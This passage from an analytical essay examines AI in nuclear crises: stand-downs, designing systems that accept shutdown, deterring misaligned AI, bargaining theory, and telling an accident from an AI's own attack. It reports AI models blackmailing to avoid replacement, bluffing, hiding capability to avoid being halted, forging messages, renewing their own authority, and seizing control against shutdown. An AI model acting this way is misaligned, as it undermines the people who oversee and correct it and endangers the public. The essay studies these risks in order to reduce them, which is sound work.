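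But if a government showed inspectors everything, its rival would learn where to attack. For arms control in general, Schelling suggested checking a sample large enough to reveal cheating but too small to make a surprise attack much easier. Suppose a state has 100 units and inspectors check 20 at random. If 10 units are still running, the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is still running, the chance is 20 percent. Sampling could therefore catch a government that was secretly keeping a tenth of its force ready, but would probably miss a single system that had refused to stop.

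Governments would depend less on inspections if engineers built limits into the systems before a crisis. For example, a system's authority to fire could expire every three days unless its headquarters renewed it. Suppose a stray system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each day. If its owner takes 50 days to find it, the total risk is 4.9 percent, but a three-day limit cuts this to 0.3 percent. By the formula above, each state's critical risk would then be 9.4 percent instead of 13.5 percent, so conceding would again be nearly as safe as Schelling assumed. Limits on fuel or on where a weapon can fire would also help by keeping stray systems away from the rival's cities.

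In wartime, a rival that knew about the three-day limit could jam communications for three days and then attack, so governments might choose much longer limits. Even a three-day limit wouldn't stop a misaligned system that had found a way to renew its own authority.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would prevent AI-enabled actions in command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. It describes a growing consensus that humans must keep control of nuclear launches, but says states have no agreed definitions or rules and have not held sustained talks on how to apply the principle. Governments would need at least these shared definitions and rules for a joint stand-down, and would have little time to agree on them during a crisis.

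Each government might also need its rival's help. The rival could end its jamming so that the order to stop got through, report the positions of drones their owner had lost track of, and let recovery crews into waters it controlled. It could also avoid attacking the other side's command posts, because a government that has lost contact with its forces cannot order them to stop.

A state could use this help as leverage. In 1972 the United States mined the harbor at Haiphong in North Vietnam, and in the peace agreement of January 1973 it promised to clear the mines. It began clearing them in February. In April it stopped, accusing North Vietnam of violating the agreement, and it resumed in June. Governments that agreed to help each other disable AI systems might also interrupt the work whenever they quarreled.

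### Who would disarm first

Each government would prefer the other to switch off its systems first, because a state that disarmed alone might lose the prize or invite an attack. A stand-down that stopped halfway could also leave both governments expecting an attack, and Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to strike first.

Still, a government might gain by switching off its system first. Suppose that doing so alone would give the rival a 40 percent chance of seizing a prize worth 10, an expected loss of 4. If the system carries a 5 percent residual risk of a disaster with a loss of 100, switching it off avoids an expected loss of 5. The government should therefore switch it off whatever its rival does, and should wait only if the residual risk is below 4 percent.

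If neither government wanted to go first, they could disarm in steps, each switching off a tenth of its force at a time. Whichever went first would then risk much less. A government that cheated early would gain little and would lose the safety that the remaining steps would bring. The arrangement is weaker near the end, when a cheater has less to lose, and it would fail if a small part of one side's force were enough to win.

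The steps would also take time. Schelling warned that a compellent threat has to allow enough time to comply, since a state cannot usefully threaten to bomb next Thursday unless its opponent leaves by next month. If the rival needs weeks to find and disable its systems, a threat that expires in days cannot make it finish. In such cases, Schelling thought the threatener would need a pledge or a hostage, or the ability to resume the pressure later.

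The rival might not be able to comply. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965, it wanted Hanoi to weaken the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Schelling suspected that neither government knew exactly how much control Hanoi had over them. A government that had lost control of its AI system would be in a similar position if the other side demanded that it switch the system off.

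Schelling advised threatening an enemy who might not control its own agents with a moderate risk of war instead of certain war. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival cannot comply. With the usual values, a threat of certain war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. A threat of a one-in-five chance of war if the rival does not comply is worth 8 − 4, or 4, and is still enough to make a rival with a critical risk of 16.7 percent back down if it can.

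### Designing systems that accept shutdown

An engineer might object that only badly designed systems would carry on after a settlement. Designers could add timers and several channels for receiving orders, and define the task so that obeying an order to stop counted as success. They could also train the system to give no weight to whether it kept running. If these measures worked, the residual risk would be small and conceding would bring safety, as Schelling assumed.

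This is a good answer for systems that miss an order, doubt it or consider their task unfinished. It is less convincing for a misaligned system. Developers who failed to give a system the aims they wanted would be relying on much the same training to make it accept shutdown. They might succeed, because accepting shutdown may be easier to teach than a complete set of good aims. But a simulated stand-down could not confirm that the training had worked if the system recognized the test, and simulated crises have the same problem.

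Military systems also have to resist an enemy's attempts to switch them off, and checks that block forged orders can block genuine ones too. In the earlier example, orders through three channels made the system 99 percent confident that the war was over. If the system required all three orders, and each channel independently worked 90 percent of the time after a war, it would receive all three only 73 percent of the time.

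A state with many systems needs each one to accept shutdown extremely reliably. If each of 100 systems accepted shutdown 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refused would be 9.5 percent. At 99.99 percent, the chance would fall to 1 percent.

The rival must also believe that the systems will stop, because it decides whether to back down using its own estimate of the risk that would remain. If it wrongly thinks that 5 percent of the danger would remain, it will hold out as if that were true. The state could invite the rival to watch a system shut down during a peacetime exercise, but this might reveal something about how to disable it. Schelling described a similar problem with threats, where evidence that convinces an enemy that a weapon works may also help him defend against it.

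## Whether the AI system can itself be deterred

Unlike a faulty radar, a misaligned AI system acts on what it expects to happen, so a government that could not be sure of switching it off might still get it to hold back through threats or a deal.

The conditions for deterring an AI system are much the same as those for deterring a rival state. The system must value something that the government can damage or withhold, and it must understand the threat. It must also believe that the government will carry out the threat if the system acts, and not otherwise.

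### Something the government can reach

An officer has only one life to lose, but an AI system may have many copies. Suppose a system minds only the loss of its last copy and has ten copies in different places, and the government has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one. The government would have only about a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. A self-funding agent like those Panda describes might also rent computers in the rival's territory. Destroying those computers during a nuclear crisis could start the war the government wanted to prevent.

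The government might do better to threaten the system's aim. If a system wants to complete a task, its government can cancel the task, however many copies of the system exist. One agent in the July attack on Hugging Face gave up a plan because the agent might have lost its own score. But the government has to know the aim to threaten it, and a misaligned system has good reason to hide its aims.

Threats against other copies may not work either. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), models had harmless business goals and could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a follow-up by other researchers, tested whether warnings would stop three models from blackmailing people. Warnings that other copies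 would be deactivated, or that engineers would lose their jobs, made no consistent difference, although the models generally acknowledged these consequences.

### Understanding and believing the threat

Some language models understand threats well enough to give in to them. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models played a strategy game in which each side could build a nuclear bomb. A DeepSeek model told its opponent, GLM 5.2, that it had the 25 units of uranium a bomb required, and offered a draw. DeepSeek had only 24 units, but GLM 5.2, which had 11, judged the threat credible and accepted.

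The rules also ended the match as soon as both sides agreed to peace, so GLM 5.2 had an assurance that no government could give, that its opponent would not attack after the agreement. The models refused 53 of 59 ultimatums, perhaps because accepting one meant that the opponent won.

A system that steers drones may not understand language. Its operators could deter it only through something it already predicts, such as a lower score for crossing a border.

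Belief in the threat seems to matter more than its wording. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* told models there was a 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 percent chance of an audit. As the stated chance rose, harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but telling Claude Sonnet 4 that it was in a behavioral test reduced its harmful behavior as much as a high chance of an audit did. The same statement hardly changed Claude Opus 4's behavior. The models also had no particular reason to doubt the stated probabilities, whereas a misaligned system would have many reasons to doubt a government's threats.

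### When a threat provokes

In the earlier threshold model, the system gained 4 from success and lost 1 from failure, so it needed a chance of success above 20 percent and acted from level 6. Suppose the government threatens to delete the system permanently if it tries and fails, which raises the loss from failure, C, to 3. The system then needs a chance of success above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Even at level 10, the top of the scale, its chance is 40 percent, so it never acts.

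Deterrence works only if the system expects to be safe when it does nothing. If it thinks the government will delete it anyway with probability m, doing nothing is worth −3m, and the chance of success it needs to justify acting falls to 3(1 − m)/7.

| Chance of deletion if the system does nothing | Chance of success it needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% | Never |
| 10% | 38.6% | From level 10 |
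| 25% | 32.1% | From level 9 |
| 50% | 21.4% | From level 6 |
| 75% | 10.7% | From level 3 |
| 100% | 0% | From level 1 |

If the system is sure that the government will delete it whatever it does, failure makes it no worse off. C is in effect 0, and the system acts at the lowest level with a 4 percent chance of success. Once it thinks deletion is more than about 53 percent likely whatever it does, the threat makes it act sooner than it would have without the threat. A government that threatened to delete its system and then prepared to replace it as a precaution could therefore provoke the attack it feared.

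*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows a similar effect with a different model. Its AI system earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, values each period at 99 percent of the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period. The system would accept a one-time loss of up to 48.75 to remove that danger by seizing control. By the same formula, a 10 percent chance of shutdown would raise this to about 90. Saklakov also concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system loses nothing by fighting, because people who expect an attack will try to shut it down first. But he assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that each side knows the other's incentives. If a takeover could fail, the system would have more reason to wait, and if people were unsure of its incentives, they might not strike first.

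Governments could make compliance safer for AI systems by storing them instead of deleting them. In *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, mako yass (2024) argues that storage would let people reward a system's cooperation later, and that a system that expects deletion has more reason to deceive people and escape, even at great risk of exposure. The system would still have to trust people to keep, for years, their promise to store and reward it.

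A threat aimed at an AI system's capability instead of its conduct may lead even an aligned system to hide what it can do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that this can happen when people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, the system values continuing to operate, and hiding has little downside. Tests would then fail to identify the systems the threat was meant to catch, and a system caught hiding its capability would not necessarily be misaligned.

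### Goldstein's argument that bargaining may fail

Governments could also offer the system a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines whether such deals would hold. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out far more powerful systems, which he thinks would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants.

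Goldstein starts from political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war. Suppose two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 0.4. Because war always destroys something, such a split exists whenever both sides agree on the odds and trust each other to keep the bargain. Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to have trouble both agreeing on the odds and trusting each other.

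#### Disagreement about the odds

If one side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other thinks the odds are even, they expect 0.64 and 0.4 of the pot from a war. These shares add up to more than 1, so no peaceful split can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning, and no previous war between them would help them estimate it. People who assume that machines will always obey may think humans cannot lose. Each side also has reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when strength is hard to measure.

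Political scientists dispute whether disagreement about the odds can cause war by itself. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved in 2007 that it cannot in one class of models, while *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) defended the view that it can. Goldstein's argument depends less on the answer than it might, because he thinks war is possible even when both sides know the odds.

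#### Power shifts

An AI system may become much stronger after making a bargain and then demand better terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides divide a pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, and the winner would keep both pots, less the 20 percent that war destroys. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.12, to humans. Later the AI system will have a 90 percent chance of winning, so humans can expect only 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, from the second pot. Even if the system offered them the entire first pot, they would expect a total of only 1.08 and would rather fight now.

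Both sides would gain if the system could bind itself to an even split later, but it has no obvious way to do so. Goldstein thinks sudden growth in power is more dangerous than gradual growth, and expects AI systems to improve in jumps and perhaps to improve themselves. An off switch raises the same problem in reverse, because a system that accepts one loses the power it would need to hold people to their side of the bargain.

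#### Missing focal points

Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognizing obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These are focal points, options that each side expects the other to choose because they stand out. Goldstein uses a game in which both sides get 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side expects to do better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

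Focal points create this confidence partly because both sides have similar things to protect. A government that spares enemy cities hopes the enemy will spare its own. An AI system may have no cities or civilians, and its data centers may be inside human cities, so Goldstein doubts the two sides could easily agree on limits.

#### The remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, studying how AI systems reach their decisions, and running war games. He would cap the growth of capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI, so that power shifts more slowly. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computer cluster of equal value. He also favors trading with AI systems and giving them a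 role in democratic institutions.

Territory would give governments something to threaten. The cap would be much harder to agree on, since two nuclear rivals would each want the other to stop first. None of these measures could be ready in the weeks a crisis lasts.

### Replies to Goldstein

Goldstein summarized the paper in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that a very advanced AI might be that kind of disaster. This is a good objection to bargaining with systems that ignore people's responses or are too powerful to care about them, but it is weaker for a system that changes its plans when the odds change.

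Mohseni replies that a successful bargain may still be bad for humans. In his model, humans get leverage from what an AI system needs from them and the damage they can do to it. A system that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two, measured as shares of what it can produce, add up to more than the share of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 20 percent. If the system would lose 10 percent of its output without their help and 5 percent in a conflict, their leverage is only 15 percent. If its capability then grows tenfold and humans can do no more damage than before, the 5 percent shrinks to 0.5 percent.

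Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems will become less dependent on humans as they grow more capable. If he is right, a threat that deters today's systems might do little to deter much stronger ones. He also accepts that a system with no use for anything humans own might leave them alone.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. They argue that by default humans and AI systems will each try to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even at high cost. A system with property and future income would have something to lose by fighting. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, supports this approach but concedes that giving rights to AI systems that show signs of misalignment appears risky. Mohseni doubts that this arrangement would last, because a system would respect the rules only while trade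 was worth more to it than breaking them.

### What a third player does to the bargain

Goldstein's model has two sides, but a nuclear crisis with a misaligned AI system has at least three. Gallop (2017), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that three players can end up at war even if they know the odds and can keep their promises.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose three parties share a pot worth 1, any two of them can defeat the third, and fighting destroys 10 percent of the pot. Two allies could win 0.9, so they would gain by fighting unless they already held at least that much. For all three possible pairs to hold 0.9, the parties would need 1.35 in total, since adding up the pairs counts each party twice. They have only 1, so however they divide it, some pair would gain by attacking the third party. A safe division exists only if fighting destroys at least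 a third of the pot. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the problem is more likely to arise over cyberattacks or control of computers, and such a conflict could then raise the risk of nuclear war.

A state trying to shut down its own AI system while facing a rival has two opponents. According to *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, a state between two opponents may end up fighting both even if private information affects its dealings with only one. The rival might attack before the state regains control of its system and becomes stronger. The state might also strike one opponent early to improve its position against the other.

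The system could offer each government the other's military plans in return for access to that government's own networks. Suppose that if only one government accepts, it gains 6 and the other loses 8, and that if both accept, each loses 6 because the system has access to both networks. Each government does better by accepting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither accepted. They could avoid this outcome if they told each other about the offers and could check that the other had refused, but a government might suspect that its rival had invented the offer.

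The government that accepted would also face Goldstein's power shift, since the system might no longer need an ally after winning. In an extreme scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems declare themselves the new government and win a world war with the help of many people who side with them. The systems later exterminate these human allies too.

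*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which honest help from a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. Suppose a state cannot tell small attacks from large ones and answers both with full force, so its rival attempts neither. If an AI adviser could identify the small attacks, the state would answer them mildly, which could make them worth launching. The state would be better off if the adviser always kept quiet, but the rival would not expect it to, because an adviser that wants to help has reason to share what it knows once an attack begins.

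Two rival governments may also weaken each other's threats against an AI system. Mohseni shows that a group has leverage over an AI system only if the system cannot get what the group supplies elsewhere. If both states could supply the electricity and chips it needs, a threat by one to cut it off would only send it to the other. They would have to agree to threaten it together, and keep that agreement while threatening each other.

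## Telling an order, an accident and a system's own act apart

A threat or an offer has to reach whoever is responsible for the danger, and a government that has just been attacked may not know who that is. When accidents were the main worry, the victim had to judge whether the rival government ordered the strike or nobody intended it. If an AI system can act on its own initiative, the victim must also consider whether the system struck for its own reasons, without its government expecting it.

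Human officers who attack without orders, such as the Soviet generals who shot down the U-2 over Cuba, present a similar problem, because their government may also need time to regain control. The examples below omit them to keep the arithmetic short.

### What each explanation calls for

If the rival ordered the attack, retaliation or a threat may discourage another, because the rival will consider the victim's response when deciding what to do next. If the attack was an accident, retaliation punishes people who did not choose it, and the victim does better to accept an apology and insist on repairs. If a system acted on its own initiative, neither punishing nor forgiving its government will stop it. The two governments would have to find the system, cut it off from networks and weapons, and protect the command posts that could still order it to stop.

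The table shows what the victim might lose from each response. The figures are invented, on a scale where a nuclear war would be a loss of 100.

| Victim's response | Rival ordered the attack | Accident | System's own act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Accept an apology and return to normal | 20 | 2 | 35 |
| Work with the rival to contain the system | 25 | 8 | 5 |

Retaliating against a system's own act is the worst mistake, because it could start a war and destroy the rival's means of stopping the system. Accepting an apology in that case is almost as bad, since the system keeps running while both governments relax. Joint containment is also dangerous, because if the rival did order the attack, the victim has shown its networks to an enemy and delayed its defense.

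### Weighing the evidence

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the victim at first puts the chance that the rival ordered the attack at 50 percent, the chance that it was an accident at 30 percent and the chance that a system acted on its own initiative at 20 percent. The rival then apologizes and halts its forces. The victim estimates that a rival would do this 30 percent of the time after ordering an attack, 80 percent after an accident and 60 percent after a system's own act. The last figure is lower than the one for accidents because a government that has lost control of a system may be unable to halt its forces.

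The victim combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the apology and halt under that explanation, then dividing each product by their sum, which here is 0.51.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of an apology and halt | Product | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 29% |
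| Accident | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 47% |
| System's own act | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 24% |

The victim's best response is to work with the rival to contain the system, even though an accident is now the most likely explanation. With the losses in the earlier table, the victim can expect to lose 12.3 by doing this, 15.1 by treating the attack as an accident and accepting the apology, and 26.5 by retaliating. Containment causes a fairly small loss if the attack was an accident, and it avoids the large loss that would follow from ignoring a system that is still active.

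If the victim knew the cause for certain and chose accordingly, its expected loss would fall from 12.3 to 5.1. An investigation that settled the question would therefore be worthwhile if the delay added no more than about 7 to the victim's loss.

If no apology comes, the probability of an ordered attack rises to 71 percent, and retaliation becomes the response with the lowest expected loss. A system with the goal of starting a war could therefore attack and then block a sincere apology. The victim would reason correctly from what it knew but choose retaliation, which is the worst response in this case.

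The apology is much less useful for telling an accident from a system's own act, since governments would often apologize for both. Whether another attack follows may be more informative. Suppose the chance of another attack after the apology is 30 percent if the rival ordered the first, 2 percent if the first was an accident and 40 percent if a system acted on its own. If another attack does follow, the probability that the first was an accident falls from 47 to 5 percent, but an order and a system's own act remain about equally likely, at 46 and 49 percent.

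Investigators could also run copies of the system in the same situation and vary what it had to gain, as described earlier. But they would need the system and its records, which the rival is unlikely to hand over during a crisis. Even METR's investigators, who had OpenAI's cooperation and were not under the time pressure of a war, could not settle every question about the attack on Hugging Face.

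### When a system can forge the apology

The calculation assumes that the apology comes from the rival government and that the halt is real. An AI system with access to the communications between the two governments might be able to fake either. It might forge an apology after an attack it had no part in, if it needed both countries' power grids and wanted to prevent a war. It could fake a halt by pausing the forces it controlled or by altering the reports reaching the victim's intelligence service.

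Let p be the chance that the rival government offers a real apology and a halt, and let f be the chance that a system would fake them convincingly if the government did not. The victim will then see an apology and a halt with probability p + (1 − p)f.

| Chance of a convincing fake, f | Ordered | Accident | System's own act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 31% | 20% |
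| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

At f = 1 the victim would see an apology whatever had happened, so the apology does not change its estimates. Even without detecting a forgery, a victim that believes a system could easily have faked the message learns just as little from a sincere apology.

A system might instead forge an apology only after its own attacks, so that everyone would blame a fault and nobody would look for the system. If the forgery always succeeded, an apology would raise the probability that the system had acted on its own from 20 to 34 percent. A victim who had not thought of this would still put that probability at 24 percent.

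An apology is easier to fake than a halt, which people can check in several ways. An ambassador who has just flown in from the rival's capital is harder to imitate than a video call. The victim could also send its own pilots to look at the forces, or compare images from satellites that share no software. These checks take hours or days, and they help only if the system has no access to them. They also do not show why the attack happened, since a government that ordered it can send a real ambassador to lie.

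### False excuses and true ones

A government that ordered an attack has an incentive to blame its AI system. The excuse has few drawbacks, and outsiders can't easily disprove it because the evidence is in the government's own computers. The government may also keep some of the attack's gains, such as a disabled radar or a better position at sea.

If victims usually accepted such apologies, more governments would plan one when they ordered an attack. Suppose that, in the example, attackers apologized and halted their forces 80 percent of the time, as governments do after accidents. The same apology would then leave the probability of an ordered attack at 53 percent, slightly higher than before the apology.

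A government's explanation for an attack carries more weight if it comes with a step that a guilty government would find harder to take than an innocent one would. The rival could give up everything it gained from the attack, retire the system, or let foreign experts examine it. But an innocent government might refuse an examination because the system contains military secrets, so a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

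India and Pakistan faced a simpler version of this problem in March 2022, when an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. Two days later, India said that a technical malfunction had caused the launch. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, but India carried out its own and dismissed three air force officers that August. Pakistan did not retaliate. It had several reasons to believe the launch was an accident, since the missile carried no warhead, nothing followed it and the two countries were not in a crisis. An armed missile during a confrontation would have been much harder to explain as an accident.

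A true explanation can fail to convince a victim who already suspects the rival. If the victim starts with an 80 percent probability of an order, 15 percent of an accident and 5 percent of a system's own act, the same apology and halt leave these at 62, 31 and 8 percent. This victim applies Bayes' rule correctly, as did the one in the earlier example. Johnson describes a further problem, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that a leader who expects hostility will see ambiguous information as confirming it. Such a leader might regard the apology as a trick to gain time and become more suspicious.

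Johnson also cites research finding that people attacked by an outsider often blame the outsider's whole group and take revenge on its other members. A state could face the same blame and revenge if its own system escaped its control and attacked, especially if the state seemed strong enough to have prevented the attack, as in Kydd and Walter's model.

Governments may also stay silent about accidents, as the players in Payne's simulation did. Real leaders may be reluctant to admit in a crisis that they have lost control of a weapon, and the victim would then have to treat their silence as evidence.

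### What officials asked for in an exercise

In 2025, RAND simulated a crisis of this kind in four two-hour sessions, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). A total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

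The players learned of a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the next turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

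The players favored very different responses depending on the suspected cause. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which called for moves to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They judged these options incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

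The players therefore asked for ways to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and to tell whether an AI agent had caused harm by accident or on purpose. They noted that much of the expertise is in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They also wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue agent.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defenses of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and drones. Such steps make it safer to wait. In the earlier example, it was worth the victim's while to lose up to about 7 through delay to learn the cause, and good defenses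 would reduce the harm from each day spent investigating. But the players also worried about further attacks, and uncertainty about what was coming inclined them toward more aggressive action.

The exercise is good evidence about which questions officials would ask, but it can't show how often they would get the answers wrong. The players learned the cause after one turn, whereas a real government might never learn it. Everyone played on the American side, so no foreign government apologized, lied or made a claim that the players had to judge. RAND ran the sessions before the AI incidents of 2026, and those incidents might change how readily officials would suspect an AI system.

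Players in all four sessions wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI agent. About a year later, the two governments agreed to create something similar.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The agreement covers only nuclear use, while the incidents discussed here would probably begin with a cyberattack or a drone.

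In September 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents at a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Days later, after Xi Jinping had visited Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference between them is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

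Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, nevertheless observed that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Both descriptions can be true, since the governments promised a channel but published no rules for it. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the governments were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of talks was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December.

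China's commerce ministry says the first round of the AI dialogue took place under the US-China mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This may have made the talks easier to start, because the officials already knew each other. But a trade dispute could interrupt the talks, and trade officials may not be the right people to explain a military incident at short notice.

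President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

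If both governments kept such a promise, it would prevent some incidents, but its effect on judging an incident afterward is less clear. A government that blamed its system would have to admit that it had broken the promise or lost control. Because that admission would be damaging, the excuse would be a little more believable. But a victim who trusted the promise might conclude that a human had approved the attack.

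### What a hotline can settle

The channel may be most valuable for letting a government warn its rival before the harm occurs. An attacker who warns his target gives up surprise, so he will seldom do it. Suppose that the chance of an early warning is 2 percent if the rival ordered the attack, 20 percent if an accident is on its way and 30 percent if a system is acting for itself. With the starting estimates used before, a warning cuts the probability of an order from 50 to 8 percent, whereas the apology after the attack cut it only to 29 percent. The warning does little to distinguish an accident from a system acting for itself, but the rival may be able to add what it knows about the system. A government might still abuse the channel by falsely announcing that a system has escaped and then attacking, though the victim would be on its guard.

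A government can send an early warning only if it knows that something has gone wrong, and in both the United States and China, companies develop the most advanced systems. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate column, that the leading American and Chinese developers do not currently supply the information a hotline would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The federal agency that tests AI models has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more authority over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share the job of supervising them.

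Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September, though Lee and Hedlin note that it does not require them to report to regulators. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, published on December 3, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep their models from entering systems unexpectedly. They also agreed to hire outside auditors. These controls could create the records that investigators would need after an incident, but a foreign government would have to trust both the company that kept the records and the government that passed them on.

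A hotline can carry an honest explanation sooner, along with details the victim can check, such as the location of the computers running the system, but it can't establish that a message is true. If the governments agreed in peacetime on what an alert should contain and which records each side would preserve, the victim could also tell what an evasive answer left out. Using the channel for minor incidents would give each side a record of how often the other's alerts had been accurate.

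The hotline must also be secure. In one RAND session, players pointed out that a rogue agent like the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they wanted a separate, trusted means of communication. A system that took over the hotline could do more damage than one that sent messages by ordinary routes, because both governments would have agreed in advance to take hotline messages seriously.

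The channel may not cover some incidents. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about its own models. A self-funding agent like those Panda describes might run on rented computers in several countries, outside either government's control. If it launched an attack, both governments could truthfully deny responsibility, and neither would have a model of its own to report.
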